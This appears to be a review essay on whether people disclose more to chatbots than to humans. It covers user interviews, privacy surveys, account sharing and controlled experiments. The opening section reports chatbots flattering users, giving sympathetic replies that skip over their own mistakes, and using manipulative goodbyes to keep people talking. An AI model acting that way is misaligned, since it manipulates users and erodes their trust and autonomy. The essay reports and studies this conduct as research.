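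Sympathetic language can also make people suspicious. One of Cao and colleagues' participants felt manipulated when a chatbot that had failed at a task responded to his irritation without addressing the mistake. A second participant had a similar experience and said it would make her less open. Some of Vecchione and colleagues' participants found that a chatbot kept the conversation going when they tried to end it. One had learned that companion chatbots use manipulative goodbyes to keep people talking, and had begun to move away from those apps. These participants thought that the chatbot, or somebody behind it, wanted something from them, and none complained that it thought badly of them.

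Users disagree about whether any intention lies behind such replies. Almost all of Cao and colleagues' participants said a chatbot's empathy was programmed, and one described its answers as an amalgamation of many people's experiences. On that view, "I'm sorry you're having a bad day" is a likely sentence and reveals no attitude. By contrast, one of Chiu and Foote's participants said the conversations were the companion's "own experiences to keep" and that the companion could share them with whatever "tech family" she liked. Several of Vecchione and colleagues' participants attributed the intention to the company, which they thought wanted people to stay longer.

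For *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) recruited 34 regular users aged 18 to 29 through social media, with advertisements that did not mention manipulation. Each participant read the same 11 pairs of chatbot replies, with one manipulative and one neutral reply in each pair. Participants readily objected when a chatbot posed as an authority, but they often took flattery for normal chatbot behaviour. Some held companies and developers responsible for the manipulative replies, others blamed the model or the users themselves, and many thought the blame was shared or unclear.

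Part of this disagreement is about whether the intention in question is the chatbot's or its makers'. A person can consistently believe that a chatbot has no mind and that its flattery is manipulative, because the people who built it may have wanted that effect. Someone who thinks only about the program will see nothing to resent.

### Fear of other people finding the chats

Some Character.AI users are terrified that somebody they know will read their role-plays. One felt their life would be over if that happened. Another was relieved never to have used a real name, because they could then claim the chat was somebody else's. Ma and colleagues counted 552 posts expressing such embarrassment, about 2.5% of the total.

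That count is shaky. The researchers used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to sort the posts, and in a test on 400 of them it found emotional outcomes in 74, while the researchers had found them in 33. They also analysed only public posts, so they missed anyone too embarrassed to mention the subject on Reddit. The fear is easy to understand, because even if a companion doesn't judge a violent or romantic fantasy, the chat leaves a written copy that other people might read and judge.

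Some people share an account to save money on a subscription, although OpenAI's terms forbid it. Everyone who logs in sees the same list of conversations and can open any of them. In *Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, Song, Lee and colleagues (2026) surveyed 245 account sharers in South Korea, recruited through personal contacts, social media and online university communities. Most respondents shared with family, friends or coworkers. The researchers then interviewed 36 people, 20 from the survey and 16 found through referrals.

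The most common rules people described were about privacy, usually not reading each other's chats. But 30 of the 36 interviewees admitted they had read other people's chats. Some were curious, some were checking up on a younger sibling, and some wanted to learn how other people wrote prompts. The rules were often unspoken, and even close relatives could disagree about them. In one married couple, one spouse said they could look at each other's chats, while the other said privacy mattered even between spouses.

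People changed what they typed when they knew others might see it. One participant used more formal and polite language with Perplexity because co-users could see every word. Another wanted ChatGPT to tell their fortune from their birthdate but decided not to ask. A participant who had quarrelled with their girlfriend asked the assistant whether she was the one at fault, and the girlfriend read it and demanded an explanation.

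Some people who shared an account wrote with its other users in mind. A team leader who shared a work account asked ChatGPT for English conversation practice and adjusted the wording to make the English look better. The team leader deleted most other chats, in case colleagues saw them as someone who did nothing but work or didn't know something they should, and kept personal questions for a separate free account. Another participant hoped co-users would read the chats and learn something good from them.

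Two interviewees preferred sharing an account with strangers or distant acquaintances to sharing with a friend or a brother, because they felt less self-conscious. A stranger could do more harm with a birthdate or a bank detail, but is less likely to bring up what someone asked the assistant. People who shared with strangers or distant acquaintances did worry more about their personal data leaking.

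In the privacy calculus, the assistant reduces J, the cost of the listener's judgement, but the shame may return in L, the loss if somebody else finds out. Suppose that admitting a debt to her sister would cost a woman 4 units of shame, and that admitting it to ChatGPT costs her none. If the sisters share an account, and she takes 30 in 36 as the chance that her sister will look, the expected shame is 4 × 30/36, or about 3.3. Using the machine has saved her only 0.7 units. (The real chance of any particular chat being read is probably lower, since the interviewees admitted only to having looked at some.)

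### Judgement by the assistant, the company or other people

Chiu and Foote use communication researcher Philipp Masur's distinction between horizontal privacy, which concerns other individuals, and vertical privacy, which concerns institutions. They treat the companion as the other individual and its maker as the institution. Human readers must be added as a third category to cover the shared accounts and the Character.AI posts, because a user may fear those readers even while trusting both the assistant and the company.

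The table shows what each group feared. A dash means that the researchers report nothing on the point.

| Participants | The assistant | The company | Other people who might read the chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 people who had felt empathy from a chatbot (Cao and colleagues) | A few felt manipulated | Yes, especially over who sees the chats and how the company uses them | Some wanted passwords on sensitive chats |
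| 15 companion users (Chiu and Foote) | Seldom, though some feared it would respond differently | Many did; others trusted it or were resigned | Little, as the companion knew none of their friends |
| 18 people seeking emotional support (Vecchione and colleagues) | They felt little judgement, but some resented being kept talking | Concern varied widely | One imagined somebody logging in |
| 20 companion users (Eom and Renner) | They felt free to say almost anything | – | – |
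| Character.AI users on Reddit (Ma and colleagues) | Sometimes, when a character hurt them | – | Yes, with dread in some posts |
| 36 account sharers (Song and colleagues) | – | – | Yes, and many changed or deleted what they wrote |

When people worry about the company, they worry about what it will keep, use or pass on. They rarely say that it will think badly of them. One of Cao and colleagues' participants said that the law obliges healthcare professionals to protect what patients say, but that with a chatbot company he did not know who saw or analysed his prompts. Some of Chiu and Foote's participants, however, were more afraid that the company would lose their conversations than that it would collect too many, because the companion's memory of them would be lost too.

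A person may correctly believe that the assistant does not judge them and still have good reason to keep quiet. But people's feelings about the assistant affect how far they trust the company, even though a warm manner is no evidence of how long the company keeps the chats. One of Cao and colleagues' participants assumed that the makers of a chatbot designed to be empathic would make security a high priority, so he would be more likely to share personal details with it than with ChatGPT. One of Chiu and Foote's participants was more careful with ChatGPT, "the very intelligent box", than with a companion that felt more like a person.

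Some companion users talked freely about their feelings but gave false names, or withheld photographs and government identity numbers. This protects them fairly well from being identified by a company, but much less from a husband who picks up the phone, because he already knows whose chats they are.

### The people these studies could not reach

Nearly everyone in these studies was still using the tools. Vecchione and colleagues required weekly use, Chiu and Foote required companion use within the past three months, and Cao and colleagues accepted only people who had felt empathy from a chatbot. Eom and Renner acknowledge that people on companion forums are probably already invested in these systems. Anyone who tried an assistant, felt judged by it and stopped using it was unlikely to be interviewed.

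Interviews with current users could greatly understate how many people feel judged by a chatbot, because those who feel judged may stop using it. Suppose 100 people confide in a chatbot, 30 of them feel judged, and 24 of those 30 stop using it. If everyone else continues, 76 users remain, of whom 6 feel judged. A researcher who interviewed all 76 would find that about 8% felt judged, compared with 30% of the original 100.

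Nobody knows how many such people there are. Some people cut back for happier reasons. One of Eom and Renner's participants deleted a therapeutic chatbot after six months because they could now manage without it. There may also be selection in who starts, since people who find human judgement especially painful may be the most likely to try a machine. The interviews therefore explain why a machine appeals to those who stay with it, but they can't show how most people would feel. They also can't show whether the belief makes anyone disclose more, because that takes an experiment.

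Song and colleagues came closest to observing people as they left, because they recruited people who shared an account rather than people who liked confiding in an assistant. Several participants had felt watched by other people, not by the machine, and some moved their private questions to an account of their own. A researcher who looked only at the shared account would have missed those questions and found polite requests and English practice.

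## Surveys of beliefs about chatbot privacy

About half of American adults never use a chatbot, so interviews with users cannot show what this half believes. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of both users and non-users. Pew, whose main funder is the Pew Charitable Trusts, questioned 5,119 American adults between February 17 and 23, 2026, from a panel it recruits mostly by writing to randomly chosen addresses. The survey asked whether the increased use of AI would make people's personal information more secure, less secure or not much different. Of those surveyed, 71% said less secure, 3% said more secure, 10% said not much different and 16% were not sure.

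The margin of error is only 1.6 points, so chance matters much less than the wording of the question, which was about AI in general. Someone who answered "less secure" may have been thinking of voice-cloning scams or their bank's software. When the same people named the first kind of AI that came to mind, only 29% mentioned chatbots. The 71% therefore measures general unease about AI, and the share who think ChatGPT in particular will expose them could be quite different.

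Pew Research Center asked the 2,502 people who did not use chatbots how much each of five possible reasons for not using them applied. Concern about how their personal information would be used was a reason for 79%, and a major one for 54%. But 83% also said they weren't interested in chatbots, so many of those with privacy concerns would probably stay away even if those concerns were resolved. Only 14% thought that other people would judge them for using one. That is a fear of looking lazy or foolish to friends and colleagues, and it has little to do with being judged by the chatbot.

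Pew asked people whether they "ever use" a chatbot, so its non-users may include people who tried one, felt uncomfortable and gave up. The interviews missed these people, and Pew's figures do not separate them from people who never tried one.

Many people who use chatbots expect AI to make their information less secure. Among all adults, 71% expect this, and 51% are non-users. Even if every non-user expected it, that would leave 20% of adults who expect it and use chatbots anyway, or about four in ten users. The true share is probably higher. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, and 63.6% agreed that they had privacy concerns about their conversations.

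### What people know about training, staff and courts

The most detailed American figures on knowledge come from DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 adults, which the company ran from June 17 to 27, 2026. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products, and it published the results on a page that also promotes its own chatbot service, so it gains if readers find other chatbots alarming. It used an online panel with quotas for age, gender and region, and did not weight the answers. Its figures deserve less trust than Pew's, but it did ask about particular facts:

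- 53% did not know, or were not sure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default.
- 25% knew that courts or the police can subpoena chats.
- 43% knew none of six facts about who can see or keep chats, including that staff may review them and that employers can access work accounts.

Two academic surveys in Britain tested some of the same knowledge and got very different answers, though both recruited through Prolific. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, screened 3,270 adults, chosen to match the British population by age, gender and ethnicity, and analysed answers from 906 who used a chatbot at least weekly. Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025), in *Hoovered up as a data point*, surveyed 211 people who used one at least monthly. Of its five researchers, four work at University College London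 and one works at Google, which makes one of the chatbots.

| Survey | People | Question | Share who knew about training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuckDuckGo | 1,944 US adults, including non-users, June 2026 | Did they know that most chatbots train on chats by default? | 47% |
| Grosse and Ebert | 906 weekly users in the UK, June and July 2024 | Did they know that their data could help to improve a model? | 36% |
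| Malki and colleagues | 211 monthly users in the UK | Had they heard of a company using someone's chat history to train its models? | 76% |

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a study of developers' privacy policies, found that every developer it covered trained on chats by default, so respondents who thought this happened were right. Some of the gap between 36% and 76% may reflect growing awareness, but the questions also differed. Malki and colleagues had learned from a pilot that some people did not know what model training was, so they defined it at the start. They then described a case and asked whether participants had heard of such a thing. It is easier to recognise a practice that someone has just described than to know what happens to one's own chats.

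The same thing may have happened with legal access. Among Malki and colleagues' participants, 46% had heard of the authorities using a chat history as evidence in a criminal investigation, compared with DuckDuckGo's figure of 25% for subpoenas. Forty percent of Malki and colleagues' participants had heard of a developer's staff reading chats. Anyone who quotes a figure for how many people "know" these things should include the question that was asked.

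All of these figures depend on people admitting ignorance, but Malki and colleagues also asked a question with a right answer. They showed participants an invented settings screen and asked what would happen if they opted out of training. 54% correctly answered that future chats would be excluded from training but the model would keep what it had already learned. Another 36% thought the model would lose what it had learned from them, and 10% thought the setting would do nothing. Random guessing would have split the wrong answers about equally, so the gap suggests a shared belief that opting out also applies to past chats.

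Many respondents were similarly mistaken about deletion. About three-quarters expected a deleted chat to be permanently erased at once, although OpenAI may take 30 days to erase it. 43% thought the model would also lose the patterns it had learned from the chat, either immediately or within days. Only a handful of people had expressed such beliefs in the interviews, but a third or more of the survey respondents held them. The survey sample was larger, but its 211 Prolific users still don't represent the British public well.

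Fewer people knew that they could opt out. Grosse and Ebert put the share at 14%, and Malki and colleagues put it at 29%. Only 15 of the 211 participants in the Malki study had opted out.

### What people say they share

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports on a Pew survey of 3,488 American adults conducted between June 22 and 28. In the survey, 34% said they used chatbots for health. When asked how comfortable they would be sharing personal health information with a chatbot, 29% of these users said extremely or very comfortable, 42% said somewhat comfortable, and 26% said not too comfortable or not at all comfortable. Because the largest group chose the middle answer, a summary could emphasize either that 71% are at least somewhat comfortable or that 68% are no more than somewhat comfortable.

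More than half of these health users, or 18% of all adults, used chatbots to get health information they were uncomfortable talking about. This fits the interviews, in which people told chatbots things they were ashamed to tell another person.

DuckDuckGo's figure on secrets suggests the same thing but is harder to interpret. In its survey, 32% of AI users said they had told a chatbot something that they had withheld from a close friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. Withholding it from any one of these people counts, so a man who asked a chatbot about his haemorrhoids could truthfully say yes if he had told his wife and doctor but not his colleagues. Among parents who use AI, the figure was 43%. DuckDuckGo at one point summarised this as things they had "never shared with another person", a much stronger claim than the question supports.

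People's willingness to share also depends on whether the information seems relevant. When Malki and colleagues told participants to assume that each kind of information was relevant to their task, only 21% were "not at all willing" to share their health and medical history, compared with 66% for identifying contact details and 93% for banking details.

Gumusel, Yan and Otenen (2026), in *From Awareness to Practice*, built on the British survey by surveying 267 users in the United States, who gave more guarded answers. The researchers recruited through LinkedIn, X, Reddit and their own contacts, so the sample is young and highly educated. When asked, "How comfortable are you with sharing personal information with LLM chatbots?", about 61% said they were uncomfortable or very uncomfortable. When asked which kinds of information they were most hesitant to share, 95% ticked credit card numbers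 and 70% medical information.

Americans may be much more private about their health than the British, but differences in the survey questions could also explain the gap. The American question did not tell people to assume that the information was relevant, and it asked about hesitating, which is milder than refusing. Contextual integrity would predict a difference from the wording alone, because a blood pressure reading belongs in a conversation about dizziness but would feel strange to give to a machine for no reason.

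In the largest survey on this point, *LLMs for health*, Beets, Jansen and colleagues (2026) questioned 1,388 adults in September 2025. The participants came from a Dutch panel based on a random sample of households. Each imagined having two health conditions, one more sensitive than the other, and taking questions or a doctor's letter to a chatbot. One scenario involved anaemia and another an eating disorder. Participants then said how likely they were to want to share personal information, such as their medical data, with the chatbot.

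Participants' willingness to disclose depended less on whether the condition was physical or psychological than on what they thought of chatbots. Those who saw more benefits were more willing to disclose, and those who saw more risks were less willing. Participants were also less inclined to use a chatbot for the more sensitive conditions, which seems to conflict with Pew's finding about uncomfortable topics. But the example scenarios began after a visit to a doctor or psychologist, so the imaginary patient had already had the embarrassing conversation that an ashamed person would mainly use a chatbot to avoid.

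Self-reports probably understate how much people share, because people may not notice what they have revealed. Grosse and Ebert give the example of somebody who types "I'm suffering from depression, what can I do?" and thinks of it as a question rather than a disclosure. In their survey, 37% of leisure users said they never gave a chatbot sensitive information, and 13% said they always edited it out. At work, where a mistake could get someone fired, 22% said they always edited it out. Conversation records are a better source for what people disclose.

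### Why worried people share anyway

Privacy researchers call the gap between stated concern and behaviour the *privacy paradox*. KFF (2026), a non-profit health policy organisation, measured both for AI tools in a poll of 1,343 American adults between February 24 and March 2, 2026. It found that 77% were very or somewhat concerned about the privacy of medical information that people give to AI tools. Of the 32% who had used AI for health in the past year, 41% had uploaded personal medical information, such as test results or doctor's notes, and 65% of those uploaders were concerned about its privacy.

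Uploaders are about 13% of adults, so for the overall figure to reach 77%, concern among everyone else must be about

(77 − 0.13 × 65) / 0.87 ≈ 79%.

The share of people who are worried is roughly 14 points lower among those who upload than among those who don't. This explains part of the paradox, but not most of it, because 65% of uploaders are worried too. The poll probably included fewer than 200 uploaders, so that figure could be off by about nine points, but a majority would still be worried.

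The uploaders' concern and comfort may be less contradictory than they seem. Only a quarter were "very concerned", and a person can be somewhat concerned and somewhat comfortable at the same time. In the privacy calculus, concern means only that the expected loss is above zero, and a large enough benefit can outweigh it.

People who say they worry about chatbot privacy may also be thinking of risks other than training. Malki and colleagues asked people how concerning they found each of ten scenarios. In that survey, 59% were quite or very concerned about a company selling predictions of someone's finances to credit agencies, and 63% about hackers leaking chats, but only 9% about training. Someone with these views could honestly tell a pollster that they worry about privacy and still leave the training setting on.

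When people's privacy concerns do conflict with what they share, several explanations can fit the same survey answers. Suppose a woman tells a pollster that she has uploaded her blood test results to a chatbot and that she is concerned about their privacy. She may not know that the company can train on them, or she may believe that deleting the chat would undo the training. She may think that technology companies already have everything about her, so one more document makes no difference. Or she may have decided that getting an explanation tonight is worth the risk.

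There is some evidence for each explanation. Ignorance is common, and DuckDuckGo reports that 58% of people were uncomfortable with companies training on their chats. But in Malki and colleagues' survey, about three-quarters of the people who knew about the opt-out had not used it, so ignorance of the opt-out can't be their reason. Participants had also heard of training more often than of any other scenario and worried about it least. Malki and colleagues suspect that people took "training" to mean ordinary product improvement and did not realise that a model can memorise what they typed. If so, some people who say they know about training would worry more if they understood it.

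Resignation appears mainly in people's written answers. One of Malki and colleagues' participants said that avoiding the app was no protection because "you're still hoovered up as a data point". Of the 151 people who gave usable written answers, 14 expressed cynicism or distrust of this sort. Some of them shared freely because they believed their data was already everywhere, while others trusted nobody and guarded their details more closely. A survey that measured only cynicism would therefore predict disclosure poorly.

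The Dutch results are the best evidence that people weigh benefits against risks when deciding what to disclose. Participants who saw greater benefits were more willing to disclose, and those who saw greater risks were less willing, as the privacy calculus predicts. But the same pattern would appear if some people simply like chatbots, since they would tend to rate the benefits high, the risks low and their own willingness high without weighing anything. Participants gave all these ratings in a single sitting, so the survey can't show which came first.

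Some people who weigh the privacy risk have poor alternatives. In KFF's poll, 19% of those who used AI for health said a major reason was that they could not afford to see a provider, and 18% said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. Among users under 30, the figures were 29% and 38%. A young man without a doctor who uploads a photograph of his rash may understand the privacy risk but badly want an answer, so his choice does not show that he finds the company's terms acceptable.

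A researcher could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. For example, a study could teach half of a group of uploaders how training works. If that half then uploaded less than the rest, ignorance was part of the reason for uploading. If they carried on as before, they might be resigned or might think the trade worthwhile. Finding out which would take a further test, such as offering them an equally good assistant that kept nothing.

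## Experiments comparing disclosure to machines and to people

People who say they tell a chatbot more than they would tell a friend are comparing what they did with what they imagine they would have done. An experiment can test whether people disclose more to a machine by randomly assigning them to a machine or a human listener, so that the two groups should otherwise differ only by chance. Researchers have run such experiments since at least 1969, and have often found that people fear judgement less when they think the listener is a machine. It is much less clear that people then say more.

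### Computer forms and human interviewers

The early experiments used questionnaires. Weisband and Kiesler (1996), in *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms*, combined 39 of them, published between 1969 and 1994, in a meta-analysis. Each compared a computer form with an interviewer, a paper form or both. Because the questionnaires used different scales, Weisband and Kiesler worked out an effect size for each experiment:

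d = (average disclosure on the computer − average disclosure otherwise) / standard deviation

Here d is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's scores vary. The average d was 0.62 when computers were compared with interviewers. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical person at the computer disclosed more than about 73% of the people who faced an interviewer. When computers were compared with paper, d was 0.20, and the equivalent figure was about 58%. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from removing the interviewer, with the computer adding a little.

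The effect was larger for sensitive subjects such as mental health and crime (0.35) than for other subjects (0.16). Results also varied considerably between experiments. When Weisband and Kiesler left out the six most unusual experiments, the average effect fell from 0.33 to 0.21.

Gnambs and Kaspar (2014), in *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes*, confirmed the smaller of the two effects with far more data, 460 comparisons covering 125,672 people. In their meta-analysis, people filled in surveys on paper or on a computer, without an interviewer asking the questions. They admitted to more socially undesirable behaviour, such as illegal drug use, on the computer. The difference was greatest for the most sensitive behaviours and when people answered alone.

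Gnambs and Kaspar cite an earlier review of seven studies, in which reports of illegal drug use were typically 1.3 times as high when people filled in the survey themselves as when an interviewer asked the questions. So if 10% of people admit drug use to an interviewer, about 13% would admit it on a form. Most of the extra admissions are probably true, because people tend to under-report such things. For example, surveys have put smoking rates up to nine percentage points lower than biological tests have.

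Weisband and Kiesler give two possible reasons why people disclose more on a computer than on paper. Answers can seem to "disappear" into the machine, so people forget they have an audience. Many early programs also did not let people go back and change an answer. Some of the extra disclosure may have been things people would have crossed out on paper.

The effect shrank over the years, from 0.63 in experiments published up to 1982 to its lowest level in those from 1992 to 1994, though it did not disappear. The decline doesn't seem to have come from people growing more careful as they learned about computers. Students, who presumably knew more about computers than other adults, were no less affected, and Weisband and Kiesler cite a study in which computer scientists disclosed even more on a computer than other people did.

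Researchers at the University of Southern California used a virtual interviewer, an animated figure that asks questions aloud and responds to the answers, which makes it more like an AI assistant than a form is. Chief Healthcare Executive, a trade publication, reported that soldiers described more symptoms of post-traumatic stress to this figure than on a survey, even when the survey was anonymous. The result held in a second group of 132 service members. The format may explain part of the gap, since a spoken interview leaves more room for an answer than a survey question does. The researchers compared the figure with surveys, so we can't tell from this result how much the soldiers would have disclosed to a human interviewer.

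### The same interviewer, described in two ways

Replacing a person with a computer changes many things at once, including the voice, the face and the follow-up questions. In *It's Only a Computer*, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues (2014) kept these nearly constant and varied what people believed about who controlled the interviewer. They recruited 239 adults through Craigslist and had each of them talk to the virtual interviewer, which asked about topics such as sleep. They told some participants that the interviewer was fully automated, and others that a colleague in another room could see and hear them and was choosing what it said.

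The researchers also had a hidden person choose the figure's responses in some sessions and software choose them in the rest, regardless of what participants had been told. This let them separate the effect of believing in a human operator from the effect of having one.

Participants who believed that the interviewer was automated scored 16.5 on a questionnaire about fear of being judged, compared with 18.6 for those who believed that a person was operating it. They also scored lower on self-presentation (56.3 against 59.8), which was measured indirectly by whether people claimed implausible virtues, such as never regretting a decision. Whether a person was actually operating the interviewer made no difference to either score, so the differences came from what participants believed.

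The effects were modest. The paper reports an effect size (d) of 0.75 for fear of judgement, but its averages and standard errors imply about 0.4. The analysis covers only 154 of the 239 people. The researchers dropped some sessions because the software failed or the hidden operator found out what the participant believed. They apparently dropped more than 50 other people for answering incorrectly when asked afterwards who had controlled the interviewer. If one description was harder to believe than the other, these exclusions may have removed different sorts of people from the two groups, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the remaining groups were comparable.

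This version of the study did not measure whether people disclosed more. One participant who had heard about the operators complained, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there," but that is only a guess. The researchers' own institute, the USC Institute for Creative Technologies, describes a journal version of the experiment in *Dr. Gale Lucas’s Human-AI Interaction Research Featured in Fast Company*. It says that human coders judged participants who believed the interviewer was automated to be more willing to share, and that software that reads facial expressions detected more willingness to show sadness. Both measures are better than asking people how they felt, though neither counts what anyone revealed.

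This experiment is also hard to apply to ChatGPT because its two descriptions of the interviewer differed both in whether the listener was a machine and in whether anybody was watching. People who were told that the interviewer was automated had reason to think nobody was following their answers. Users of present-day assistants also talk to a machine, but its maker keeps the conversation and may let staff read it, so users who know this match neither of the 2014 groups. A third group could have been told that the interviewer was automated but that people might read the transcript later. If that group had been as guarded as the people who were told about a live operator, the benefit of the automated interviewer would have come mostly from being unwatched rather than from talking to a machine.

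### Equal intimacy, and more words for a human

Most experiments with chat partners have not found that people say more to a machine than to a person. *Replika in the Metaverse* (McStay, 2022) describes a study by Ho, Hancock and Miner in which 98 people chatted online with what they believed was either a chatbot or a person. The study measured how people felt afterwards, not how much they said. Those who confided in the supposed chatbot got as much emotional, relational and psychological benefit as those who confided in the supposed person. Talking about feelings helped more than talking about facts.

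A finding of no difference among 98 people is also fairly weak evidence. If the true effect were 0.4, about the size of the 2014 result, a simple two-group comparison of that size would miss it roughly half the time.

Croes and colleagues found that people told a chatbot and a human partner equally intimate things. People feared judgement less from the chatbot but trusted the human more, and the effects of these two differences on disclosure could have cancelled each other out.

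In a later experiment, people said more to a chatbot when it was introduced as human. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes work by Gabriella Warren-Smith, Guy Laban and colleagues, who had 22 adults chat with two identical chatbots in random order. The researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a research assistant called Sam. Both followed the same script, which asked about health, work, social life and personal goals. People wrote longer answers to Sam, felt they had disclosed more and found the conversation more comforting.

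Most participants suspected that Sam, like D12, was a chatbot. So the experiment tested the effect of how Sam and D12 were introduced more than the effect of what participants believed about them, and some participants may have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted. People may also feel that they owe a research assistant a proper answer. Participants' replies to D12 were shorter but expressed stronger emotions, both positive and negative, so it isn't clear whether Sam or D12 got more personal answers.

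A much larger study found a similar result for length. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 492 German university students, who exchanged written answers with a partner to questions such as what their most treasured memory was. The partner's answers had been written in advance, some by students and the rest by Google's language model PaLM 2 in the character of invented students. In the second experiment, with 334 participants, the researchers also varied whether they described the partner as a human or an AI.

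Participants wrote about 182 words in total to a partner described as an AI and 198 to one described as a human. They also felt less close to the AI. But their answers were equally revealing word for word by the researchers' measure, the share of words that a program counted as being about oneself, emotions or other people. The score was 34.1 for both partners. The study probably had enough participants to detect anything but a small difference.

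People used self-revealing words at the same rate with the supposed AI but used fewer words in total, so they disclosed slightly less overall, roughly 62 self-revealing words against 68. The measure is crude, however, because "I love my friends and my family" would score far higher than "The second biopsy found a tumour," even though the second sentence reveals more.

Other researchers have used real robots and real people. In *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots*, Laban, Morrison and colleagues (2025) describe their earlier experiment, in which people shared more with a human than with a humanoid robot. They also cite another group's finding that people were less tense with a robot, especially if they were socially anxious. According to *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (2025), controlled comparisons found no real difference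 in the topics people chose with a human, a robot and a voice-only agent. People may therefore raise much the same subjects with a machine but say less about them.

### A question about hearing voices

The least favourable result for machines comes from a medical scenario. In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026) asked 373 adults to imagine a mental health consultation in which they said they felt cut off from friends and family. The consultation ended with the question, "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" The wording was the same for everyone, but one group imagined a doctor in the room, another saw a screenshot of a text chat with a doctor, and the third saw the same chat with "MindGuideBot", labelled on screen as an AI system.

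People who imagined talking to a doctor in the room were the most willing to disclose private mental health information, with an average score of 4.78, compared with 4.23 for a doctor on a screen and 3.85 for a chatbot. Alsaad and colleagues conclude that people are less willing to disclose this information to a chatbot than to a human. Their results support this for the doctor in the room, but the difference between the chatbot and the doctor on a screen could easily be due to chance.

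The second comparison isolates the effect of the machine, but it also had a problem, because many of the people who were supposed to be thinking of a doctor seem to have had a machine in mind. Participants rated how far they agreed, on a scale of one to seven, that they had chatted with a machine. The chatbot group averaged 5.9, and the group with the doctor on the screen averaged 5.1.

Participants also felt no less inhibited with the chatbot. In principle this contradicts the 2014 result, but their scores for feeling uninhibited and for being willing to disclose were highly correlated (0.88). People who are only imagining a conversation may not tell these apart. Alsaad and colleagues suggest that mistrust outweighed any relief from judgement. That is plausible, but they did not measure trust or privacy concerns.

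### Interviews that an AI conducts

Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, had a voice assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o interview 15 students in the United States about their use of AI tools. A researcher stayed on the video call throughout, sharing a screen and taking notes. Even so, when asked about the experience afterwards, five students said they had felt more comfortable or more willing to share because nobody seemed to be observing or evaluating them. One described it as "more anonymous".

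Some of the students also put in less effort. One "just didn't feel the need to delve deeper" into the answers. When a person asks a question and seems interested in the answer, people feel some obligation to reply fully, and these students felt less of it. He Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish people's willingness to bring something up from how fully they then develop it.

The bot's interviewing technique may partly explain the students' thin answers. It asked for an example or more detail in only 4.9% of its turns, and it often asked several questions at once, so students tended to answer the first and forget the others. A human interviewer using the same technique might have got equally thin answers. The study had no human interviewer asking the same questions, so its results cannot separate the effect of the students' attitude to machines from that of the bot's technique. The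 students' typical answer was about as long with the bot (18.4 words) as in the later conversation with the researcher (18.6 words), but the two conversations covered different topics.

### Why the results disagree

The experiments changed different things and counted different things as disclosure. The table leaves out Ho, Hancock and Miner, whose outcome was benefit.

| Study | How the listeners differed | Evidence of disclosure | Feelings towards the machine | Disclosure to the machine |
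|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gratch and colleagues | Description; real operator varied separately | Observers' ratings, in the journal version | Less fear of judgement | More open |
| Croes and colleagues | Chatbot or human partner | Intimacy of what people said | Less fear, less trust | Equally intimate |
| Warren-Smith and colleagues | Name and introduction | Written answers | Less comforting, slightly friendlier | Shorter, more emotional |
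| Kleinert and colleagues | Description; real source varied separately | Written answers | Less close | Shorter, equally revealing per word |
| Alsaad and colleagues | Imagined doctor or chatbot | Stated willingness | No less inhibited | Less than to a doctor in the room |
| He Zhang and colleagues | No human comparison | Students' own accounts | A third more at ease | Some answers shallower |

Fear of judgement is only loosely related to how much people disclose. In the privacy calculus, people weigh the expected benefits of disclosure against its risks. Talking to a machine usually reduces the risk of being judged by the listener, but it may also reduce the benefits or increase the expected loss from exposure.

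Suppose a woman who hears voices is deciding whether to say so. With a doctor she puts the benefit at 10, the shame at 4 and the expected loss at 2, which comes to 10 − 4 − 2 = +4, and she tells him. With a chatbot the shame is only 1. But she doubts that it can treat her, so the benefit is 5, and she has no idea who will keep the record, so the expected loss is 5. The total is 5 − 1 − 5 = −1. She feels less judged by the chatbot and tells it nothing. (These numbers are invented.)

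This would explain why Croes and colleagues found that less fear came with less trust, and why the machine made little difference when people discussed their goals or a treasured memory. Few people are ashamed of a treasured memory, so talking to a listener that can't judge them brings little relief. The questionnaire studies, by contrast, asked about drugs and crime, and the machine's advantage was greatest on the most sensitive questions.

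Few admissions carry more stigma than hearing voices, so the medical scenario looks like an exception. The difference may lie in what people expect to happen after the admission. Someone who admits to drug use in a survey expects neither help nor consequences, whereas a patient who admits to hearing voices may want treatment and may fear what happens next. So although stigma makes people more willing to disclose to a machine, they may prefer a doctor when they expect treatment or other consequences. This explanation fits the results, but the part about doctors rests on a single experiment in which nobody disclosed anything.

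Imagined disclosure is also weak evidence because a person reading a screenshot has no symptoms to describe and gets no relief from describing them. People asked to predict their own behaviour may fall back on their general opinion of chatbots, which is often low. The interviews with users had the opposite problem, since almost everyone in them had already chosen to confide in a machine.

How the listener actually behaves also affects disclosure, but experiments that change only the listener's description are designed to exclude this effect. In Kleinert and colleagues' first experiment, all participants believed their partner was human. When the questions were personal, participants' answers were slightly more revealing if PaLM 2 had written the partner's side (34.8 against 33.3), a difference that only just reached statistical significance. The students PaLM 2 invented had talked about themselves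 and their feelings more than the real students had, and participants apparently responded in kind. This suggests that an assistant could draw people out through the way it writes, even if the label "AI" makes them write a little less.

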